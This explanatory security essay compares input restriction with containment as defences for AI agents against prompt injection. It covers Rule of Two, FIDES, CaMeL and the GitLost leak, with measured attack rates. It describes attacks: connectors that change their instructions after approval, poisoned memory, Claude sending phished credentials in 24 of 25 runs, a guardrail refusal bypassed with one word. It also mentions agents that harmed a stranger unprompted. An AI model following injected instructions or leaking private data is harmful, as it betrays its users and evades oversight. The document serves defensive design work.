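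Other products have the same weakness. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, a flaw Aim Labs had found in a Microsoft product, and predicted more cases in popular agents. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) describes how text hidden in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could lead a coding agent to use a developer's permissions to reach sensitive data.

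Anthropic points out that auditing a connector does not audit the data it delivers. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still deliver a README file containing hostile instructions. Companies usually vet software by reading its source code, verifying its signature and fixing the version they install. These checks address the risk of malicious code in the connector itself, but they do not examine the text that later passes through it.

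A better response is to label each item instead of the channel that delivers it, as GitHub does with its integrity levels. A similar system for Salesforce could mark the description on a web form as a stranger's text while trusting an employee's notes on the same customer. This works only if the database records who wrote each field. If the form's software saved every answer under a company account, a label based on the account would be wrong.

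Even with correct labels, restricting the agent to trusted inputs would make it less useful, because strangers write the leads it is meant to process. But the owner could use the labels to identify risky text, then have a person review it first or give it to a model that cannot access the rest of the database.

### Trusted people who are deceived or hacked

Any agent that takes requests has to trust the person who makes them. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, an employee trusted a deceptive e-mail, and Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic used the same prompt in every run, so the figure measures how often Claude complied once the employee had been fooled, not how often employees fall for such e-mails.

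An input allowlist would have made no difference, because the instructions arrived as the user's own request. Labelling inputs by author would not have helped either, since the software could not detect that someone else had written the prompt. Users could tell the agent which parts of a request they had copied from elsewhere, but a person who trusts the sender has little reason to do so.

Attackers can also take over a trusted account. GitHub Next acknowledges that its software will still label malicious comments "approved" if someone gains control of a maintainer's account and posts them throughout a project, because the comments come from the maintainer's account.

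A maintainer can also approve hostile text by mistake. In projects that use emoji reactions as approvals, a thumbs-up on a stranger's issue raises its trust label, even though the maintainer might only mean that the bug is real or the suggestion is good. People have used these reactions for years to express agreement, so a project that gives them a security function needs to make sure its maintainers know.

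Requiring more than one person's approval reduces the danger from a single hacked or careless maintainer. GitHub's "merged" level partly allows for this, because the agent sees only work that the project has accepted into its code, not comments from a hacked account. If the project also requires a second maintainer to review each change, an attacker has to deceive or hack two people. Once the maintainers discover the problem, they can block the account.

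These measures suit an agent that works on existing code, but not the issue-sorting agent, which needs to read issues soon after people file them. Blocking an account also doesn't protect against what the agent read before anyone noticed. GitHub Next relies on the sandbox, the network firewall and the limits on the agent's changes to keep the damage small in the meantime.

### Approved tools that change

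An owner who installs a connector on their own computer can read its code and keep the version they checked. A remote connector runs on someone else's servers, and Anthropic warns that its operator can change how it behaves at any time after the owner approves it.

Connectors change often. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors for Claude and ChatGPT over about six weeks in May and June 2026. In that time 931 of them, or 37%, changed their capabilities, permissions or other features. Existing connectors gained 1,686 tools, and vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, which a model uses to decide when to call a tool. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could alter data rose from 3 to 10. Another 21 connectors were read-only when the study began but could write by the end, and some could send e-mails. The changes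 rarely came with a notice or a new request for consent.

PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, so it has an interest in presenting change as a danger. Most of the changes are probably ordinary product development, and the study does not report that any of them caused harm. But they can soon make an owner's approval out of date. A connector that was read-only when an owner approved it in May might have been able to send e-mails in June.

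Connectors can also add new text to the agent's context. During the study, ChatGPT introduced a field where connectors can give the model standing instructions, and 283 connectors were using it by the end of June. Most used it to help agents operate the connector properly. One instructed agents to submit feedback whenever a tool gave poor results, and PromptArmor notes that this feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work.

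Criminals have also used inputs that change after approval. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Pillar found in August 2026. Someone was distributing a malicious connector through proposed changes to public GitHub projects. The connector offered to format and summarise text, and at first it did nothing suspicious. After three tool calls, it changed its instructions and told the agent to look for passwords, keys and other sensitive information. An owner who tested the connector once or twice would have seen only the harmless version.

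A changed connector can also affect how the agent uses other tools, because the model reads all their descriptions together. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a connector that supplied random facts later rewrote its description. The new description made the agent send the user's messages to a stranger through a legitimate WhatsApp connector, which the user had approved and which had not changed.

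In another case the harmful change was in the connector's code. In September 2025 an impostor published postmark-mcp, a package that appeared to connect agents to the e-mail service Postmark. Postmark says the impostor built trust over 15 versions and then released one that secretly copied users' e-mails to an outside server. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the impostor had copied a legitimate project and added a single line, and the package had about 1,500 downloads a week. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to two days later.

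Owners can have their software save each tool's description when they approve it, compare it with the current one before every session or call, and stop if they differ. This should catch changes like the one in Deadbugz. Owners have to add this check themselves because, according to PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull*, as of April 2026 the Model Context Protocol had no built-in way to track such changes or require a new approval.

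If connectors keep changing at the rate PromptArmor measured, a company that uses twenty of them should expect about seven to change every six weeks, some several times. Someone has to decide whether each change is acceptable. People who see many harmless changes may start approving them without looking, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts. To reduce the number of requests, the software could ask for approval only when a connector gains write access or new instructions, but then no one would review the other changes.

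Comparing descriptions also misses changes in what a tool does, because the operator of a remote connector can change the program behind it and keep the same description. Owners of local connectors can pin the version, refusing updates until someone has checked them. This would have protected anyone who stayed on an early version of postmark-mcp. However, a connector usually depends on other packages, and pinning the connector does not necessarily pin those. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the security company Corelight in which pinned connectors silently downloaded new versions of the packages they relied on.

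Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory, and advises users to treat any others as untrusted and run them on fake data first. This advice is sensible because little checking happens elsewhere. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX indexed 15,465 public MCP servers and found no vetting by the marketplaces that list them. Some of the servers depended on expired domains, the kind of neglect that made ForcedLeak possible.

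Giving each allowlist entry an expiry date would force someone to review old approvals. This is useful against neglect but offers little protection against an attacker who moves quickly. A yearly review might have caught the lapsed Salesforce domain, but it would not have caught postmark-mcp, which turned malicious within two days. Reviewing entries every two days would be too much work for most owners.

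### Text that gains trust as it moves

Untrusted text can become trusted when someone copies it into a trusted system. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's security staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, and the hostile prompt was now in messages from trusted employees. The staff added a distinctive string of characters to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up, but the string could not stop an agent from following the prompt.

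GitHub's integrity levels have a similar gap. GitHub treats everything in a private project as approved because it reasonably assumes that only trusted people can post there. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a private project, the complaint becomes approved text, because the label records who posted it and where, but not who wrote it.

An agent can make a text more trusted by saving it. Many agents keep a memory between sessions, such as notes about the user's preferences or a file of standing instructions for a project. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in such a place returns every time the agent starts. This makes it more dangerous than the same text on a web page, which the agent might read once and ignore. Saved text can influence the agent in every later session, and by then it looks like the agent's own notes. Removing the page from the allowlist would not remove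 the saved copy.

According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point reported in July 2026 that attackers had moved from single hostile prompts to planting configuration files that agents load and trust in every session. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within ten days that month.

A main agent can assign parts of its work to other agents, called sub-agents. A sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading a risky web page and returning only a few structured facts, so the main agent never sees the page. Anthropic points out that this arrangement becomes a weakness if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's report more than it would trust the page. The report might still contain a hostile instruction from the page, which the main agent could mistake for the sub-agent's own.

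The owner may not know that another model is involved. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and found that 189 appeared to call a second AI service to fulfil requests. A reply from one of these connectors may be text that another company's model generated from material the owner has never seen.

The natural solution is to keep a text's label attached as it moves. A summary would take the lowest integrity level of anything that went into it, and a saved memory would keep a record of its source. One of Biba's looser policies works this way. Memories could also expire, so that an unnoticed hostile note would eventually disappear.

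Labels attached this way tend to shift from trusted to untrusted over time. If the issue-sorting agent reads one stranger's report and then writes a note about the day's work, the whole note becomes untrusted, including the parts that came from maintainers. After a few weeks, most of its memory might be too untrusted to read. The maintainers could keep separate notes for each source, but the agent would then have trouble remembering anything that combined information from several sources. Labels also disappear when a person copies text into a program that doesn't record them, as in the Slack example.

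Inspecting the text itself avoids some of these problems because it works without knowing where the text came from. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can examine each result before the model reads it. Anthropic says a small, fast model can do this, and recommends checking results from trusted tools as strictly as web pages. It also expects agents will need classifiers to check saved memory and files when a session starts.

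Inspection would probably catch many crude attacks that an allowlist lets through, including instructions a stranger enters in a sales form. But it slows the agent down, and Anthropic accepts that it is not a perfect defence. Nasr and colleagues got past most of the detectors they tested by adapting their attacks. An owner who adds inspection to cover gaps in the allowlist again relies on a model to recognise hostile text, which the allowlist was supposed to make unnecessary.

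A stricter fix is to let a sub-agent return only a number or one choice from a fixed list, much as Trident does. An instruction hidden in a malicious page then has almost no way to reach the main agent.

### Harm without hostile text

Even an input allowlist that worked perfectly would not prevent some harms. One agent removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist, and OpenAI agents encouraged one another through a shared package cache, though no outside attacker had written to any of them.

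Trusted text can also be wrong without being hostile. Suppose a project's set-up guide tells developers to clear a test database before they begin, and the team later starts using that database for live records. An agent that follows the guide will delete the records. The guide's author was trustworthy and the instruction was once correct, so a filter based on trust would let the instruction through. A developer might notice that the database was full of recent orders and stop to ask, but an agent may not.

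An attacker may also break into the software around an agent without sending the agent anything. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on Mittwald, a German web host whose connector let customers' AI assistants manage their accounts. The attacker used a flaw in the connector to read the session tokens of customers who had used it. These tokens keep a user logged in, so anyone who holds one can act as that user without a password. The attacker used them to compromise 56 customer projects. David recommends tokens with narrower permissions, better logging and a security review before a connector goes live, none of which restricts what an agent reads.

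## What each strategy protects against, and how they combine

Input restriction makes an attack less likely to reach an agent, while containment limits the damage from a successful attack or a mistake. Most owners need some of both. The balance depends on what the agent has to read, what it could damage, and how often it goes wrong without an attacker involved.

### Estimating the expected loss

A simple expression separates the things an owner can change. It is an illustration, not a way to price a real risk:

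expected loss per run = (*q* × *p* + *m*) × *L*

Here *q* is the chance that hostile text reaches the model during a run, and *p* is the chance that the model follows it. *m* is the chance that the model makes a damaging mistake unprompted, and *L* is the loss when an attack or a mistake happens. Input restriction lowers *q*, training lowers *p* and *m*, and containment lowers *L*.

Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times. Hostile text reaches the model in 1% of runs (*q*), the model follows it 1% of the time, and each successful attack costs $50,000 (*L*). If the model never errs by itself, the company should expect one successful attack and a loss of $50,000. An input allowlist that cuts *q* tenfold reduces the expected loss to $5,000, and so does a sandbox that cuts *L* tenfold. Using both reduces it to $500, because the two reductions multiply.

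The picture changes if the model also makes one damaging mistake in every 10,000 runs:

| Defence | Expected loss with no mistakes (*m* = 0) | Expected loss with one mistake per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Input restriction (*q* cut tenfold) | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| Containment (*L* cut tenfold) | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Both | $500 | $5,500 |

Containment still removes 90% of the loss, but input restriction now removes only 45%. Even a perfect allowlist would leave the $50,000 loss from the model's own mistakes.

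The $500 figure also assumes that nothing defeats both defences at once. FIDES, which Microsoft added to its Agent Framework toolkit for building agents in May 2026, uses labels on data both to hide untrusted text from the model and to block risky tool calls. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that if a developer forgets to label a data source, FIDES treats everything from it as trusted and public. A stranger's text from that source would then reach the model, and its label would not cause FIDES to block the tool calls that followed. If such a mistake restored the original risk in just 1% of the company's runs, the expected loss would almost double, from $500 to $995. If it affected every run, the loss would return to $50,000. Attackers also search for these mistakes, so the affected runs would probably attract more than their share of attacks.

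The numbers in the expression can also affect each other. An allowlist stops an ordinary stranger more easily than someone who has stolen a maintainer's account, so the attacks that get past it may succeed more than 1% of the time.

The expression also leaves out the value of lost work. In the example without mistakes, the allowlist saves $4.50 per run. If it also makes the agent skip one task in ten, and each task is worth $50, the company loses $5 per run to save $4.50.

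### Five threats compared

An average loss hides large differences between threats. The table compares how the two strategies deal with five of them.

| Threat | Containment | Input restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text | Limits the damage to what the agent's permissions allow | Keeps the text out, if the filter covers every route and nobody has copied the text into a trusted place |
| A compromised insider | Limits the damage, unless the insider can also change the limits | Does little, because the insider's text counts as trusted; requiring a second reviewer helps |
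| A careless user | Limits the damage, and an approval step may catch the mistake | Does nothing, because the request comes from the user |
| A model error | Limits the damage | Does almost nothing, since the model can err on trusted text |
| A flaw in the boundary | Fails, unless there is a second boundary | Makes it harder for an outsider to direct the agent to the flaw, but does not stop the agent from finding it |

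Containment helps against everything here except a flaw in its own boundary, because its limits apply to a tool call regardless of what caused it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* recommends assuming that an agent could do anything it can do for a user by mistake or for an attacker as well.

Input restriction covers fewer threats than containment, but it can prevent attacks whose damage containment would only limit. This matters when even a small loss is unacceptable. For example, an agent that summarises medical records has to read them, so a sandbox may limit how many records an attack exposes, but disclosing even one would still cause harm.

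Chu divides an agent into seven layers, including its memory, its tools and the outside software it depends on, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on GitHub issues cannot detect a malicious update to a connector. This is a good reason to use several controls, but the argument is about detection, and a sandbox can limit the damage from an attack that nobody has detected.

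### The lethal trifecta

Willison's lethal trifecta, published in June 2025, is the combination of three properties that leaves an agent open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Designers can use it to decide quickly where to intervene.

Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Removing untrusted content is input restriction, and removing private data or external communication is containment. The designer can therefore remove whichever one the agent needs least.

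External communication is the hardest to remove completely. Willison points out that an agent can send data out by loading an image from a web address or giving the user a link to click. He lists well over a dozen attacks on products from vendors such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send data out. Those fixes do not help an owner who combines tools from several vendors, because the dangerous combination exists only in that owner's agent.

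Writing for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that agents deployed in enterprises often have all three properties.

The trifecta covers data theft but not sabotage. A hijacked agent can delete a project's issues without reading private data or sending anything out.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta widened the idea four months later. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

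- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or its owner needs another reliable way to check them.

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant searches the web and has access to the user's private data (A and B), so it must ask before it books anything and may not visit web addresses it composed itself. A research assistant browses the web and fills in forms (A and C), so it runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts. An internal coding agent can change live systems (B and C), so Meta would filter its inputs by author. The first two designs rely on containment, and the third relies on input restriction.

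An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session. It might research a question on the open web, then gain access to internal systems and lose the ability to communicate externally. The switch has to be one-way, because text from the web remains in the agent's context and may contain a hostile instruction.

Willison supported the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted inputs and the power to change state as safe. An agent with that combination can do harm without any private data, for example by closing hundreds of valid bug reports. Meta's definitions partly address this objection. Property B covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and Meta's example of an agent without property B works in a test environment. If the bug reports matter to the project, the issue tracker is arguably a sensitive system, and an agent that can edit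 it while reading strangers' text has all three properties. But someone then has to decide which systems are sensitive, which makes the rule harder to apply.

The rule is a minimum requirement, because an agent with B and C can still do harm if its model makes a mistake. Meta acknowledges that following the rule does not protect against mistakes, excessive privileges or a user who approves a warning without reading it. It describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute.

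mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) raises the question of whether changing state includes writing to the agent's own memory, and suggests that Meta probably did not mean it to. Suppose an agent with A and B reads a hostile web page and saves a note about it. The next day it starts a new session with B and C, and reads the note. Each session follows the rule, but the attacker's text has reached an agent that can act on it. Owners can avoid this by treating saved notes as untrusted input unless they know where the contents came from.

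### The low-water-mark rule

The one-way switch resembles the low-water-mark rule, one of Biba's looser policies. When a program *s* reads an object *o*, the program's integrity level *i*(*s*) drops to the object's level *i*(*o*) if that is lower. The program can then no longer modify anything above its new level.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why an agent needs both parts of the rule. Lowering the level records that the agent may have read something hostile, and the limit on writing stops the agent from acting on that text where it matters.

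Suppose the maintainers give level 1 to their own text and the project's source code, and level 0 to strangers' text and issue labels. The issue-sorting agent starts each run at level 1 and may edit code. After it reads a stranger's report, it drops to level 0 for the rest of the run, so it can change labels but not code.

The rule combines the two strategies by making the agent's permissions depend on the origin of what it reads. It doesn't require anyone to hide strangers' reports or depend on a model to recognise an attack. However, useful tasks often begin with reading something untrusted, so the agent may lose the permissions it needs almost immediately.

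In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft measured how much this matters. They ran the AgentDojo benchmark on GPT-4o with three designs: an ordinary agent, the same agent with low-water-mark checks, and FIDES, which the paper introduced. The table gives the share of tasks each design completed without attacks, and the number of successful injections in separate runs with attacks.

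| AgentDojo environment | No checks | Low-water-mark checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful injections, all environments | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The low-water-mark checks stopped every attack, but task completion fell by about half in office work and by more in banking and Slack. It did not fall in travel, because the policies let agents use many travel tools even after reading untrusted text.

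### FIDES

FIDES tries to keep the agent's level high by not showing it untrusted text unless it needs to see it. Suppose a user asks an agent to check three e-mails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. FIDES can handle this as follows:

1. The agent fetches the e-mails. FIDES stores the untrusted parts in variables, and the main model sees only the variables' names.
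2. The main model asks a separate model, which has no tools, whether any of the e-mails requests a meeting. FIDES forces the answer to be yes or no.
3. The main model reads the answer. The owner's policy can let it act on this, because an attacker who controlled the e-mails could influence only one bit of information.
4. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the date, time and guests into another variable. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

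An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar, but could not make the agent forward the inbox. If the main model reads a whole e-mail instead, its level drops as under the low-water-mark rule.

Before each tool call, ordinary code applies two kinds of policy. The first allows an important action only if the model chose it before reading anything untrusted. The second allows data to go only to people its label permits to read it. Without these checks, the model could open any variable, and 21 injections succeeded against FIDES.

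With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the low-water-mark agent. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, the advantage grew to about 16 points. FIDES did worse on the travel tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, but its completion rate on those tasks rose from 41% to 68% with o1.

Some of the remaining failures were by design, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. FIDES also does not hide which tools the agent calls, so an attacker who can observe the calls may be able to infer some private information.

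In Microsoft's current version of FIDES, which it still calls experimental, one untrusted issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes the issue from the context. Developers can have FIDES ask a person when a call breaks a policy, but this brings back approval fatigue.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is stricter. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model writes a short program for the whole task from the user's request, and never sees what the tools return. A quarantined model with no tools extracts facts from untrusted text, such as an address in an e-mail. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these tags before every tool call.

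A hostile e-mail can therefore change a value in the program or affect which existing branch runs, but it cannot add a step. The tags are there because a wrong value can also do harm. If the program sends a document to an address found in an e-mail, an attacker may be able to supply that address, and a policy can block the program from sending a private document there.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. CaMeL's developers also showed that it can leak information indirectly, for instance through errors an attacker deliberately triggers.

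AgentDojo suits a design that plans everything in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Their own benchmark has 60 open-ended shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks that each require the agent to adapt and to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice to log in before paying. On this benchmark, with four models, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. An undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 38% of the time. DRIFT, a defence that can revise its plan, completed 30% and let 0.8% of attacks succeed.

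The test put designs that rely on approval at a disadvantage, because the researchers told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. Even so, a fixed plan is a poor fit for a task where the agent has to discover the next step as it goes.

### Newer designs

Much of the work in 2026 tries to let an agent adapt without following instructions from untrusted sources. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, which lets untrusted text supply information but not authorise actions. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent may use a file name from its search results, but it may not follow an instruction in those results to send a copy to someone else. SARA also records that the other person's address came from a suggested action, so the address does not become acceptable if it appears again later.

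With GPT-4o-mini, SARA cut the attack success rate from 15.8% to 0.06% on AgentDojo and from 16.1% to 0.17% on AgentDyn. The agent completed at least as many tasks under attack as it did without a defence. SARA's results on open-ended tasks are much better than CaMeL's. But SARA uses a model to interpret the user's request and the text the agent reads, and the attacks used four fixed styles of wording, so an attacker who studied SARA might succeed more often.

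*Kairos* (2026) addresses a related problem. Software outside the model can observe what the agent reads and does, but not how its reading leads to its actions. Kairos therefore keeps a record of the values the agent has received from trusted sources, and nothing the agent writes can add to that record.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when agents pass work to each other, using a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database that contained a hostile instruction. A coordinating agent then included the database text in its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and e-mailed private data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2%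 with separately protected agents and 0.0% with the fix. The fix reduced task completion, though only modestly for the strongest models.

A similar problem arises when an agent passes text to its own later sessions. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the low-water-mark rule to an agent's memory. If the owner withdraws trust from a source, the withdrawal still applies after the agent restores an older saved state.

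Some of the new designs also limit mistakes that no attacker caused. CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's whole program against the owner's rules before any tool runs. If a security team forbids its agent to disconnect a computer without approval, CaMeLoT can reject a plan that has no approval step and send the model an explanation, which the model can use to revise the plan. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer.

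*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks each piece of code a model writes before any of it runs. The code can use only the tools and data the surrounding program has made available. If one line fails the check, none of the code runs, so a mistake caught in the last line cannot leave a task half done. An agent using *LACUNA* solved 76% of 392 customer-service and similar tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent. *APPA* (2026) checks every proposed action in the same way regardless of whether an injection, a hallucination or poor reasoning led to it.

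Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, so they may not hold against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks tool calls against rules, using an attack meant to persuade its rule-writing model to allow a harmful action. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the researchers tried one handwritten attack on a small model, and adapting the attack may have made it less persuasive to the agent itself. Progent also cut task completion under ordinary attacks from 45% to 27%.

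### An e-mail assistant

An assistant that reads an inbox and sends replies has all three properties in Meta's rule, and Meta considers removing each one. If the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, most attacks would fail, but the assistant would ignore every new customer. Without access to private data, it could work only in a test environment. The practical choice is to limit sending, so that the assistant writes only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

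A list of trusted recipients would still miss some leaks. Microsoft gives the example of a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered e-mails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet authorised to see them. The agent might include Priya's figures in its reply to Marco, even though nobody has attacked it.

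Labels can prevent this. Alex and Priya may read Priya's e-mail, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's, so only Alex may read a reply based on both. The software will not send that reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco into the original e-mail, the assistant could have replied by itself.

Containment has to be the main defence here, because the agent's job includes reading mail from strangers. Labels make containment less burdensome, since the user has to check only the replies that would show information to someone new. Neither approach stops a hostile e-mail from distorting a summary that the user then relies on. Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on actions do not prevent this kind of harm, and the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes it from its aims.

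### A coding agent in a private repository

Input restriction blocks much less of what a coding agent needs to read when the agent works in a company's private repository, because colleagues wrote most of that material. Meta's design for an internal coding agent filters every source by author and lets a person restore material that the filter wrongly removed.

Once the filter is in place, the model's own mistakes become the main concern. Suppose filtering reduces *q* to 0.01%, while *p* stays at 1%. Hostile text then causes damage in one run in a million. If the model makes a damaging mistake once in 10,000 runs, mistakes account for 99% of the expected loss, and a stricter filter would barely reduce it. The company should work on containment next, for example by giving the agent a copy of the database instead of the live one.

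The agent will also need some outside text, such as a software package's documentation. It could look this up in a separate session without access to the private code. Its notes from that session would still be untrusted, so the company should either let the agent bring back only limited facts, such as a version number, or lower its permissions after it reads anything longer.

### The issue-sorting agent

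The issue-sorting agent has to read strangers' reports, so its maintainers cannot reduce *q* much without defeating its purpose, but they can greatly reduce *L*. If the agent works only on a public project, holds no credentials and can change only the labels on the issue that started the run, the worst likely result is a wrong label. GitHub's safe outputs can enforce such limits. Suppose correcting a wrong label costs $5. Even if hostile text reached the agent in 1% of 10,000 runs and the model followed it every time, the expected loss would be $500.

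The risk grows if the maintainers also have the agent read private files or fix simple bugs. Microsoft uses a similar agent to demonstrate FIDES. After the agent reads a stranger's issue, the software blocks it from editing the project's files. If the issue then leads it to open a private file, the software also blocks it from posting a public comment. The agent can still read and classify the issue.

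The maintainers could therefore use integrity labels to set permissions instead of hiding reports. For a stranger's report, the agent would choose a label and suggest a reply for a person to review. If it needed to run code from the report, it would do so in a sandbox without network access. For a report from a maintainer, it could also propose a fix. An attacker who took over a maintainer's account would gain that permission too, so a second person should review each fix before it becomes part of the project.

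## Why both strategies depend on configuration

The protections suggested for the issue-sorting agent are all settings. Somebody has to decide which projects its access token can open, whose text it reads and what it may post, and keep those decisions up to date. In several incidents in 2026, the necessary controls existed, but the people responsible had set them too loosely or wrongly believed they were working.

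### GitLost

GitHub opened Agentic Workflows to public preview in June 2026 and advertised an integrity filter, read-only permissions by default, a sandboxed container behind a firewall, and safe outputs to check the agent's changes (GitHub, 2026). A month later, the security company Noma showed that a workflow on the platform could publish a private file.

Levi's *GitLost* describes the workflow, which started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text, could post a comment in reply, and had read access to other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. The researchers filed an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive but also asked about a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking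 a Private Repo* (2026) points out that Noma used its own repositories, so nobody else's data leaked.

Noma published the workflow's files, so outsiders can check most of its settings. The table draws on mcp.directory's *GitLost*, an analysis of those files.

| Control | Setting in the test | Why it did not stop the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Declared permissions | Read-only, for the workflow's own repository | They did not limit a separate access token that could read private repositories |
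| GitHub's connector | Read-only | The agent only had to read the private file |
| Safe outputs | One comment allowed | The leak was a comment |
| Threat detection, which scans proposed changes | On | It did not recognise the comment as a leak |
| Integrity filter | Present, with its level and list of repositories filled in when the workflow ran | Unknown, because the published accounts do not give the values |

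The token's broad access contributed most to the damage. GitHub explains that an agent can read other repositories only if the owner supplies a personal access token that covers them. The integrity filter also has a list of permitted repositories, which by default includes every repository the token can open. GitHub Next notes that the filter can narrow the token's access but cannot widen it. An owner who supplies a broad token and keeps the default list therefore gives the agent access to every repository the token covers. Restricting the list to public repositories would have protected the private file even with the same token.

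The agent never held the token. GitHub keeps such credentials in a separate gateway so that a hijacked agent cannot leak them. But the gateway still used the token's authority on the agent's behalf, which makes it another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

The integrity filter is harder to judge. On a public repository it defaults to the approved level, which hides outsiders' issues from the agent. If the test issue came from an account in Noma's organisation, the filter would have treated it as trusted. If it came from an outsider, either someone had lowered the level or the text reached the agent by a route the filter did not cover. The test proves that text in an issue could cause the leak, but not that a stranger's issue would have got past the default filter.

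GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes another default, which lets only people with write access or higher start a workflow. This would not help when a trusted person or an automatic rule assigns a stranger's issue, because the check applies to whoever starts the run, not the issue's author.

The last obstacle was a guardrail that depended on a model's judgement. The model refused the request at first, but treated it as part of its existing task after the researchers added one linking word. Accounts differ about which guardrail this was. Expert Insights describes a refusal by GitHub Copilot, mcp.directory describes a failure of threat detection, and the published workflow lists Claude Opus 4.6 as its model.

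### Product flaw or misconfiguration?

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. GitHub's guardrails, which were meant to prevent this kind of leak, failed. Noma did not think a code change could fix the problem, so it suggested a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added the warning or answered questions from The Register. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* later reported an update to GitHub's documentation but did not describe it.

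Several developers commented on Noma's test issue that Noma was at fault. Its researchers had created a token, given it access to private repositories and connected it to an agent that answers public issues. GitHub had already told owners in its documentation to give each workflow access to as few repositories as possible. mcp.directory accepts this but argues that any demonstration has to create the conditions it demonstrates. The practical risk depends on how many real organisations have a similar set-up, and mcp.directory can only guess that some do.

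The developers are right about the immediate cause, since a narrower token would have prevented the leak whatever the model did. But GitHub could also have prevented it. Its software can detect that a file comes from a private repository and that a comment will be public. GitHub already records secrecy labels for this purpose, but it did not enforce the rules that use them. Enforcing those rules would have blocked the comment despite the broad token.

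InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who argues that private repositories were never a security boundary and kept code private only because every reader was a human employee. This is too strong, because a token limited to one repository is a real boundary. But his argument explains why a company that has long given its staff broad read access might give an agent the same access without much thought.

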